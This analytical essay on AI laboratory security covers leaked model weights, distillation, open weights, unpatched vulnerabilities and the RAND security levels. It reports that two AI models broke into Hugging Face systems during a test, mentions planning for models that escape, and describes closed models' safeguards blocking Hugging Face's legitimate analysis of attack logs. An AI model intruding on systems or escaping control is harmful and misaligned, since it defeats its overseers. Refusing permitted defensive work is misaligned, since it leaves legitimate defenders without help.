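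Secrecy could matter much more for a specialised attack scaffold. Suppose a laboratory builds one that lets an open-weight model complete 40 percent of a set of realistic test intrusions, while the best public scaffold manages 10 percent, and outsiders would need six months to catch up. These numbers are invented, and no public test has shown such a gap. If one existed, secrecy would keep attackers at 10 percent for half a year, and the laboratory could use that time to find and fix weaknesses with its own tool. If the public scaffold already managed 38 percent, or outsiders could catch up in two weeks, secrecy would achieve little.

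The lead has to hold with models that attackers can get. A scaffold tuned closely to its developers' own unreleased model may help other models much less, as Inkling's poor results with Pi suggest. A laboratory can measure this by running its scaffold with the best open-weight models. It should not assume that a leak would be harmless just because the scaffold was built for a model that nobody else has.

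The scaffold also has to be hard to reconstruct from outside. Customers who install a product can study its behaviour and take their copy apart. A scaffold that runs only on its owner's servers exposes less. Even then, a paper or demonstration that reveals the central idea may let a competent team rebuild the rest with a coding agent's help.

The hardest parts to rebuild may be the ones that took long testing to get right, such as how the scaffold responds when an attack fails in an unusual network. The attacker who broke into the FortiGate firewalls had tools that often failed in that situation. If a scaffold also comes with a private collection of exploits, leaking the scaffold leaks those too.

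The six months in the example help the public only if defenders get access to the scaffold, or reports of the weaknesses it finds, before attackers have an equivalent. The scaffold's owner also needs to repeat the comparison with public scaffolds every few months, using the newest open-weight models. Once public scaffolds have caught up, secrecy mainly keeps the tool from evaluators and defenders.

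## Leaked model weights and the value of keeping weights closed

A competent team can rebuild most of a scaffold with a coding agent's help, but rebuilding a frontier model takes a large data centre, a great deal of data and months of training, all of which a thief avoids by stealing the weights. Yet the weights that have leaked since 2022 have caused far less documented harm than the leaked exploits.

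### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI, a subscription service that began with AI-written stories, added a generator of anime-style images on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and published the image model and its training code. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, report that the files and tutorials for using them quickly spread across Chinese social media. By their account, China had no image generator of its own at the time, and people there could not easily pay for foreign ones. The leak let them use for free a model that NovelAI charged $10 to $25 a month to use.

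Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how such a model affects artists. They collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission drawings, and compared full-length anime characters, which the leaked model could draw, with wallpapers, which they thought it could not draw well. They report that after the leak, the average price of the anime drawings fell by 64 percent relative to wallpapers, the number of orders rose by 121 percent, and revenue rose by 56 percent.

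These percentages can't all be right. If the price had fallen to 36 percent of its old level and orders had risen to 221 percent of theirs, revenue would have fallen by about a fifth. The paper reports changes in logarithms as if they were percentages. Converted correctly, they mean that the price fell by 47 percent, orders rose by 235 percent and revenue rose by 76 percent.

The correction strengthens the paper's main finding, but the comparison has only one market on each side. Anything else that affected anime drawings that autumn, including Stable Diffusion, the free model on which NovelAI had built its own, would look like an effect of the leak. After the leak, artists who were already on the site completed 97 percent of orders, so newcomers with the leaked model did not push them out, at least in the few months the data cover. As with leaked ransomware code, people already in the business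 seem to have benefited most. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what NovelAI lost or whether anyone used the model for abuse.

Researchers could request Meta's LLaMA model from 24 February 2023, and someone uploaded it to 4chan seven days later, on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

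People quickly got LLaMA running on hardware that a small company or a hobbyist could afford. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip and another who ran a smaller one on a laptop. It also describes a chatbot, nicknamed BasedGPT, that users prompted to produce hate speech. The chatbot's maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, so this misuse did not depend on the leak.

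In June 2023, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that they feared criminals would use LLaMA for spam, fraud and malware. The existing uses they cited were much milder. People had used it to write dating profiles and automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford had withdrawn its LLaMA-based Alpaca chatbot after it gave wrong and troubling answers. But three months after the leak was too soon to judge its effects, and investigators could easily have missed real crimes because a fraudulent email written with LLaMA looks like any other.

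The third model, known as miqu, came from the French company Mistral. On about 28 January 2024 someone uploaded it to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had shortened its numbers so it would run on less powerful computers. Another user posted an unquantised version within days.

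Mensch described miqu as an old model, but in early user tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch did not demand its removal and joked that the uploader "might consider attribution". No report seems to connect miqu to any harm. Mistral may have been relaxed about the leak because it already had better models. Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral knew whose copy had leaked.

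The clearest case of harm from leaked weights is Stable Diffusion. According to AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, the model reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, and users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The developer released the model to the public later that month. The leak therefore brought the abuse forward by days or weeks, and the much larger amount that followed the public release would have happened without the leak.

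No theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading laboratory appears to be publicly known. Fortune (2026) reported in April that outsiders had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, apparently through a vendor's systems, but did not report that they had taken its weights. An undiscovered theft is possible. Buckeye used the NSA's tools for a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to hide it.

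### What the holder of stolen weights can do

Someone who has a model's weights can run and retrain it where the developer can't see it, remove its safeguards, and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it.

Recalling a model is about as hard as recalling leaked source code. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people, examined the image models its members shared. On one sharing platform, 63 percent of the models had been deleted at least once from the site that first published them, but people could still download them elsewhere. The researchers started from working links, so they could not count models that had vanished completely, but deletion clearly failed often. The study advises sites to screen models before publication rather than rely on removing them later.

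Hardware is the main limit on what a thief can do. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is about the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. At one byte each, the largest LLaMA's 65 billion parameters need 65 gigabytes, which fit on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Amazon Ergo, the top American open-weight model in Raschka's ranking (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At the same precision, it needs at least 14 such chips, plus more memory to run. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many, but a thief would need a large data centre to serve millions of users or run thousands of agents at once.

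Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. A thief could run the model but might not know how to make the next one. He adds that a thief could not easily make money by selling access to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

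Banerjee thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he doubts they would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind. The same doubt applies to any thief who wants to use the model, so the value of keeping weights closed depends on how far behind the free models are.

### How much misuse a closed model prevents

Suppose a new closed model has a dangerous capability that open-weight models will match in six months. If a thief publishes the weights on the first day, people who would have waited for the open model can start misusing the capability six months early. Preventing the theft therefore prevents at most about six months of extra misuse by these people, because they would have the capability after that anyway.

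The benefit is smaller if the theft happens later. If open models take *L* months to catch up, the thief strikes *s* months after the closed model first appears, and it takes *d* months to get the stolen copy working, then

extra months of misuse = *L* − *s* − *d*

or zero if the result is negative. With a lead time of six months, a theft in the fourth month that takes one month to put to use gives attackers one extra month.

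Six months is an upper limit because some people could already get what they wanted from the closed model through an ordinary account. Stolen weights would help them only with requests that the developer would have refused or noticed. But lead time measures only how long the extra danger lasts, and even one month can matter a great deal because a single attack on a hospital system or a power grid could do lasting harm. Six months also gives defenders time to find and patch weaknesses with the closed model first.

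The newest estimates of the lead time are under six months for most models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests, to when the open-weight model's weights came out. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Earlier models were further behind, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 (95 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

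Other researchers mostly find a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
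| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall score | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, overall score | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
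| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are a reason to treat the others with caution. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and if open models gain more from this than closed ones, public scores understate the gap between them. For a dangerous ability with no public tests, the longer estimate may be the better guide.

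All of these figures also measure past gaps between closed and open models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Someone who stole Fable 5.2 today would keep their lead until open models reached 368, and nobody knows how long that will take.

Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is doubtful, partly because some open-weight developers may be catching up by learning from closed models, a method that could not put them ahead.

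Laboratories also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release, a thief who takes it on the first day of internal use has a seven-month lead over open models.

### A government that would build better models

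Stealing a model brings a longer-lasting benefit if the thief uses it for AI research. Criminals who get an ability early lose their advantage when everyone else can download it, but a government that uses the time to build better models keeps what it has learned.

Suppose that a stolen model makes a government's AI researchers *r* times as fast as they would be with the best model otherwise available to them. If open models take *L* months to match the stolen one, the government gains (*r* − 1) × *L* months of research.

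| Research speed with the stolen model | Months gained with a 3-month lead | Months gained with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 |
| 5 times | 12 | 24 |

Banerjee uses a fivefold speed-up as an example of what a future unreleased model might do. With a six-month lead, a government that stole such a model would finish the period two years further along than it would have been otherwise. With a speed-up of 1.2 times, it would gain about five weeks, and the theft might not be worth the trouble.

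The formula assumes that research speed stays constant. If each better model speeds up work on the next, the gains compound. But AI research also takes chips for experiments, so a government short of chips would gain less than the table shows. China's position also differs because a Chinese company makes the leading open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, stealing a model that is already released would put the best Chinese developers only two or three months ahead of where they are now. An unreleased model that greatly speeds up research would be worth far more to them.

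Lead time is therefore a poor guide to the harm from this kind of theft, which would also be hard to detect. Banerjee expects a government to avoid publishing stolen weights or selling access to them, because the developer could recognise its own model and the theft would cause diplomatic damage. The public might not learn of the theft for years, if ever.

### Training a rival on a closed model's answers

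Others can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also do it with a competitor's model by asking it a very large number of questions, though this usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. Similarly, Buckeye may have rebuilt the NSA's tools from recorded attacks, without access to the agency's own copy.

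In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

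The accusations grew during the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a letter in which Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two periods overlap, so some of the increase may come from better detection. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies in a joint advisory of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*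 (Ruberry, 2026).

The Chinese government rejected the claims. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". ABC News named four companies from the advisory, DeepSeek,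 Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and none immediately responded to its questions.

These replies mostly dispute whether distillation is wrong and barely address whether particular companies used fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is fairly specific. The company says it traced DeepSeek's to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US limits on selling them chips, so it has an interest in how the public explains their success. It says their advances "depend in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

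ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This is a little indirect evidence that distillation helps, because he would have had no reason to expect slower progress if the method were useless.

Distillers can learn only from the answers a closed model gives, and they usually end up with a weaker model than they would by stealing the weights. They also cannot distill a model that its developer keeps private. But distillation requires no break-in and can begin the day a model goes on sale, so it may help competitors narrow a laboratory's lead even if the laboratory protects its weights perfectly.

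The measured gaps already include any effect of distillation. If distillation is an important cause of Chinese progress, the gaps should widen as American companies learn to prevent it. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If open models released in 2027 are no further behind than those released in 2026, either the safeguards have failed or distillation mattered less than Anthropic believes.

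### The case for open weights

Many people and organisations have good reasons to want models that no company can withdraw. The senators who criticised Meta over LLaMA also wrote that open models allow research that closed ones do not, help outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

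The best-known example of open weights helping with security comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that two of its models had done this during an internal test, according to ORF Middle East, a research organisation. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible at the time, but it had records of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to use AI models to analyse them.

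Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried to analyze the attack records with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the records from going to an outside service.

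Hugging Face therefore advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its business depends on open models, so it had no commercial reason to add this caveat. The caveat seems justified, since the closed models failed because their developers had not yet approved Hugging Face as a defender. OpenAI has since invited it into a programme for approved organisations.

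Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East objects that such programmes cannot help the next victim, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. Anthropic's equivalent covers about 150 organisations, and he argues that hospitals or payment systems in Nairobi or Jakarta have little chance of joining. He thinks open models are their only realistic basis for defence. Developers could reduce this problem by approving victims within hours of an attack, but until they do, open models help defenders whom these programmes leave out.

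The same family of models also helps attackers. The thieves who robbed the South Korean banks used GLM-5.3, the next version, in a supporting role. Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3's hacking ability rivalled that of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricts because of that ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. Patches are the strongest defence against leaked exploits, and a model that can turn them into exploits this quickly gives defenders less time to install them.

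Making GLM-5.2 available to defenders for investigations also makes it available to attackers. Releasing a model's weights openly is easiest to justify when open models of similar ability already exist, since attackers then gain little from another, and hardest to justify for the first open model with a new dangerous ability.

### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can try to release a model with useful abilities but not dangerous ones, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. In an invented example, a model trained on all the data would pass 80 percent of a hacking test, the filtered model would pass 60 percent, and the developer's previous model passed 20 percent.

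In this example, filtering raises the model's failure rate on the test from 20 to 40 percent, but the filtered model still passes three times as much of the test as its predecessor did. Real filtering may also leave much of the ability in place, because hacking ability probably comes largely from general skill at programming and at working through long problems, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. That takes more effort than using a model that already has it, so filtering should slow down unskilled attackers more than governments.

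Filtering of this kind also affects lead time, because a filtered open-weight model could be two months behind the best closed model on overall ability and much further behind on hacking. A laboratory that wants to estimate the harm from a theft should therefore measure the gap separately for each dangerous ability. If open-weight developers filter their models and closed ones do not, closed models could keep a long lead in hacking even while the overall gap shrinks.

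Even if the arguments for open weights are right, theft is no less harmful. A developer that publishes a model can choose which one to release, remove some dangerous material and test it first, whereas a thief may take a version the developer decided not to publish. Leaked weights would also have been of little use to a company in Hugging Face's position, which could hardly have built its defence on stolen property. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta, even though anyone could already download the model Alpaca was built on through 4chan.

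## What AI laboratories should protect first

Model weights are the best-known target for theft at an AI laboratory, but a thief could also take scaffolds and unpublished training methods. Outsiders might gain access to unreleased models without copying them. They could also steal details of vulnerabilities that the laboratory's models have found in other people's software, some of which nobody has patched yet.

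No laboratory can guard all of these equally well, because every restriction costs money and slows somebody's work. The table ranks them by how much harm a laboratory could prevent for its effort. The ranking is a judgement based on earlier leaks, since nobody has measured the effects of losing most of these things.

| Rank | What could leak | Harm if it leaked | Can the owner undo the leak? | When others would have it anyway | Cost of protection |
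|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpatched vulnerabilities | High within days, even from ordinary criminals | Partly, as people install a patch | Unknown, but sooner as other models improve | Low for most, since few people need the details |
| 2 | Weights of the strongest models | Potentially the highest, mainly from governments and rich groups | No | About 2 to 10 months after release | Very high |
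| 3 | Access to unreleased models | Moderate, and lasts until the owner notices | Yes, except for what users have already done | As for weights | Moderate |
| 4 | Training methods | Slow to appear, but large if a rival has many chips | No | Months to years | High, since many staff must know them |
| 5 | Scaffolds | Usually low | No | Often at once | Low to moderate |

Vulnerabilities rank above weights, even though leaked weights would do more harm, because a laboratory can remove most of the danger from a vulnerability fairly easily. It can tell the software's maker and keep the details to a few people until a patch is out. By contrast, no laboratory can yet reliably keep its weights from a determined government.

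The order will not suit every laboratory. A laboratory whose models find few vulnerabilities should protect its weights first. A specialised attack scaffold that is far better than anything public belongs near the top, particularly if it comes with a private collection of exploits.

### Flaws that nobody has patched yet

An AI laboratory with a list of unpatched vulnerabilities is in much the same position as the NSA before the Shadow Brokers leaked its hacking tools. The NSA kept the vulnerabilities it found secret so it could use them, whereas a laboratory normally wants them fixed and so has less reason to keep a large stock. But it may build one up anyway if its models find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them.

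Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that Mozilla found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the same model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla could act quickly because it was searching its own product. A laboratory that finds flaws in somebody else's software has to wait for the maintainers to write a patch, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

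The size of the waiting list follows from a simple rule. If models find *r* flaws a month and each takes *t* months to fix on average, then over time

unpatched flaws = *r* × *t*

A hypothetical laboratory that finds 300 software flaws a month and waits three months for each patch would have a list of about 900 unpatched flaws. A model that found flaws twice as fast would double the list. At the original rate, cutting the wait to one month would shrink the list to 300. Besides guarding the list, a laboratory can therefore reduce what a thief could steal by helping maintainers write and test patches. No laboratory appears to publish how many of the flaws its models have found are still unpatched, so outsiders cannot tell how large the real lists are.

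Guarding the list is also not enough if the model leaks. A thief with the weights, or a rival laboratory with a model of similar ability, could search the same programs and find many of the same flaws. The private zero-day exploits that RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average, but people had found those by hand. If several companies' models are now searching the same software, a secret flaw will probably not last nearly as long.

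The main argument for faster disclosure over tighter secrecy is that defenders have limited time to fix weaknesses. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about this. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their view that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They urged everyone to use "the defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they have an interest in the message, but attacks did rise markedly that autumn.

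Faster disclosure also helps attackers. Skilled attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and some models can now turn a patch into an exploit before users have installed it. This risk is small for software that updates itself, such as a browser. For hospital equipment that nobody can update, a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers without protecting anyone, so the equipment's makers need to arrange other protection before they publish.

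### The weaknesses in cryptography

The hardest case so far became public on 2 December 2026, when three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The joint announcement said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, since a weakness that only a few capable attackers could use would worry an agency that guards state secrets long before it endangered the public.

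Three days later the companies identified themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the flaws in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The companies say the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

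A flaw in mathematics is much harder to repair than the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft could fix Windows with one patch, but if an algorithm is weak, every program and device that relies on it has to switch to another. The US standards agency, NIST, has already approved a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the companies say that the weaknesses do not affect it. Both had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to it, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Most organisations have less money and fewer engineers, so they will probably take longer.

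A leak of the method during those years would be very damaging, and it could happen easily because the essential idea may be short enough for one person to remember. Nobody could take it back once it leaked. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as the digital signatures that prove who sent something, an attacker could also read old messages they recorded before the change. The US government now knows about the weaknesses too, and the NSA has lost secrets of this kind before.

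Even the announcement lets other researchers know there is something to find. A researcher built an exploit from the CIA documents on WikiLeaks, though those were far more specific than the December statement. But if the companies had said nothing, few organisations would have had a reason to hurry. The government and the companies gave the warning but withheld the method, which seems the right choice while so many systems are exposed.

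Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which want to continue their research, cite her in their statement, but her argument doesn't depend on who benefits from it. If researchers in another country are likely to find the same weaknesses, stopping work in America would mostly delay warnings about them.

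The companies have not said whether the two laboratories found the same weaknesses. If they did so independently within a few months, a third laboratory could probably find them soon. If they found different ones, each weakness may be harder to find than it looks, but there are probably more of them.

The Rupture Brief makes a better objection to how the laboratories handled the findings, which is that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming confined to two laboratories and some officials. Goldwasser wants the laboratories to work with both security agencies and academic cryptographers, but the companies mention only the government. A few outside experts could check the claim that the new standards are unaffected, which matters a great deal because everybody is about to depend on them. Each expert would be another person who could leak the method, but a small group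 still seems worth that risk.

Full publication works well when nobody yet relies on the system that a model has broken, because the system is then easy to replace. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. It also described a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world is still choosing and adopting its new algorithms.

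### The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to find weaknesses in their own systems. On the same day, a few people in a private online forum also gained access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April and reported that they had used the model regularly since gaining access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

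The group had access to the model but not to its weights. Its members could send requests to a system running on computers they did not control, and Anthropic could cut off their access at any time.

Anthropic described the outcome of such an incident in a risk report that August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the report, contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw in a supplier's platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of it, and found that they had taken no weights or customer data. The summary does not mention the forum, but this is very probably the same case, because the month, the model and the length of access all match.

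Withdrawing access is much easier than recovering a stolen file. Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of learning about the group's access, but that would have achieved nothing if the group had copied the weights. The group had already had access for nearly two weeks by then, and a quieter group might have kept it for much longer.

No harm is known to have followed. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved a Mythos model. Both are weak evidence, because the source was probably close to the group and Anthropic was checking its own systems.

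David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A short calculation supports him. Suppose each organisation independently has a 2 percent chance of letting an outsider in during a year. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. With the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic's programme later covered, it is about 95 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but with any realistic figure, the chance of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of organisations.

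Lindner went further and said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The forum's access does not prove this, because one of its members worked for a contractor, and most outsiders have no such connection. A government could recruit such a person, so Lindner may be right, but nobody has published evidence that any government has done so.

Suppliers also exposed Anthropic in another way. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated its models' answers for outside companies used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. These raters were allowed to use the models, but only the suppliers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse. A laboratory can evidently restrict its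 newest model carefully for customers and still overlook what its suppliers can do.

### Defences for each way out

The Mythos Preview case involved a supplier, but earlier leaks happened in several other ways, and a defence against one often does nothing to prevent another. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits even though its network had no connection to the internet.

| Way out | Earlier cases | Main defences | What they may miss |
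|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Trenchant's exploits | Few people with access, two people to approve each use | Two insiders who cooperate |
| Suppliers and customers | Mythos Preview, Mistral's miqu | Access the owner can withdraw, no copies handed over | Misuse before anyone notices |
| Packaging errors | Claude Code | Automatic checks on every release | Kinds of files that nobody thought to check for |
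| Intrusion | NovelAI's image model | Separate networks, limits on outgoing data, alarms | Attackers with zero-days |
| Capture in use | The NSA tools that Buckeye probably rebuilt, distillation of Claude | Sparing use of secret tools, limits on mass questioning | Slow copying through many accounts |

Packaging errors are the easiest to prevent, because a program can compare each release with a list of what it should contain. Anthropic made this mistake twice with Claude Code, so it had warning before the second time.

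Insiders are the hardest threat to guard against. Williams had access to the exploits and also ran the company's inquiry into their loss. AI laboratories would make theft harder for someone in his position by requiring two people to approve access to model weights, and by giving any investigation to people who had no access and do not report to anyone who did.

The only natural protection that model weights have against intruders is their size. The strongest models take up terabytes, so a laboratory can limit how much data leaves its network and raise an alarm when someone tries to move a lot of it. Research on compressing weights implies that intruders could shrink them before moving them, which would leave the laboratory less time to react. Training methods, lists of vulnerabilities and mathematical ideas are too small to be protected this way.

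ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic says it uses for its weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, physical security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and separated networks. Most are standard practice for any company with valuable secrets. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out, and readers cannot tell which six. This may be sensible, since an attacker would like to know where the gaps are. It also means that the public list shows what Anthropic has, with little about how well it works.

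Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing a model more attractive, because they leave fewer other ways to get its abilities. Anthropic gives this as one reason attempts to steal weights are likely to increase.

### RAND's five levels and what the laboratories promise

RAND (2024) is the usual standard for judging the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies, and described 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. They included a method if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

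RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the world's most capable intelligence services, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations. With this scale, people could ask a laboratory which attackers it could stop, which is more useful than asking whether it is "secure".

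Parts of the framework now look dated. RAND wrote about people trying to steal models, while Anthropic now also has to plan for models that escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists that risk alongside theft and the chance that someone will use Anthropic's or another company's models to attack Anthropic.

Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and companies spying on competitors. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can stop those attackers yet. Its protections fall short of level 4 on RAND's security scale.

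The attackers Anthropic excludes have mattered most in past leaks. Williams was a sophisticated insider, and governments have the most to gain from stolen weights. Anthropic's openness about this is useful because it lets others assume, when they plan, that a capable government could take a model it badly wanted.

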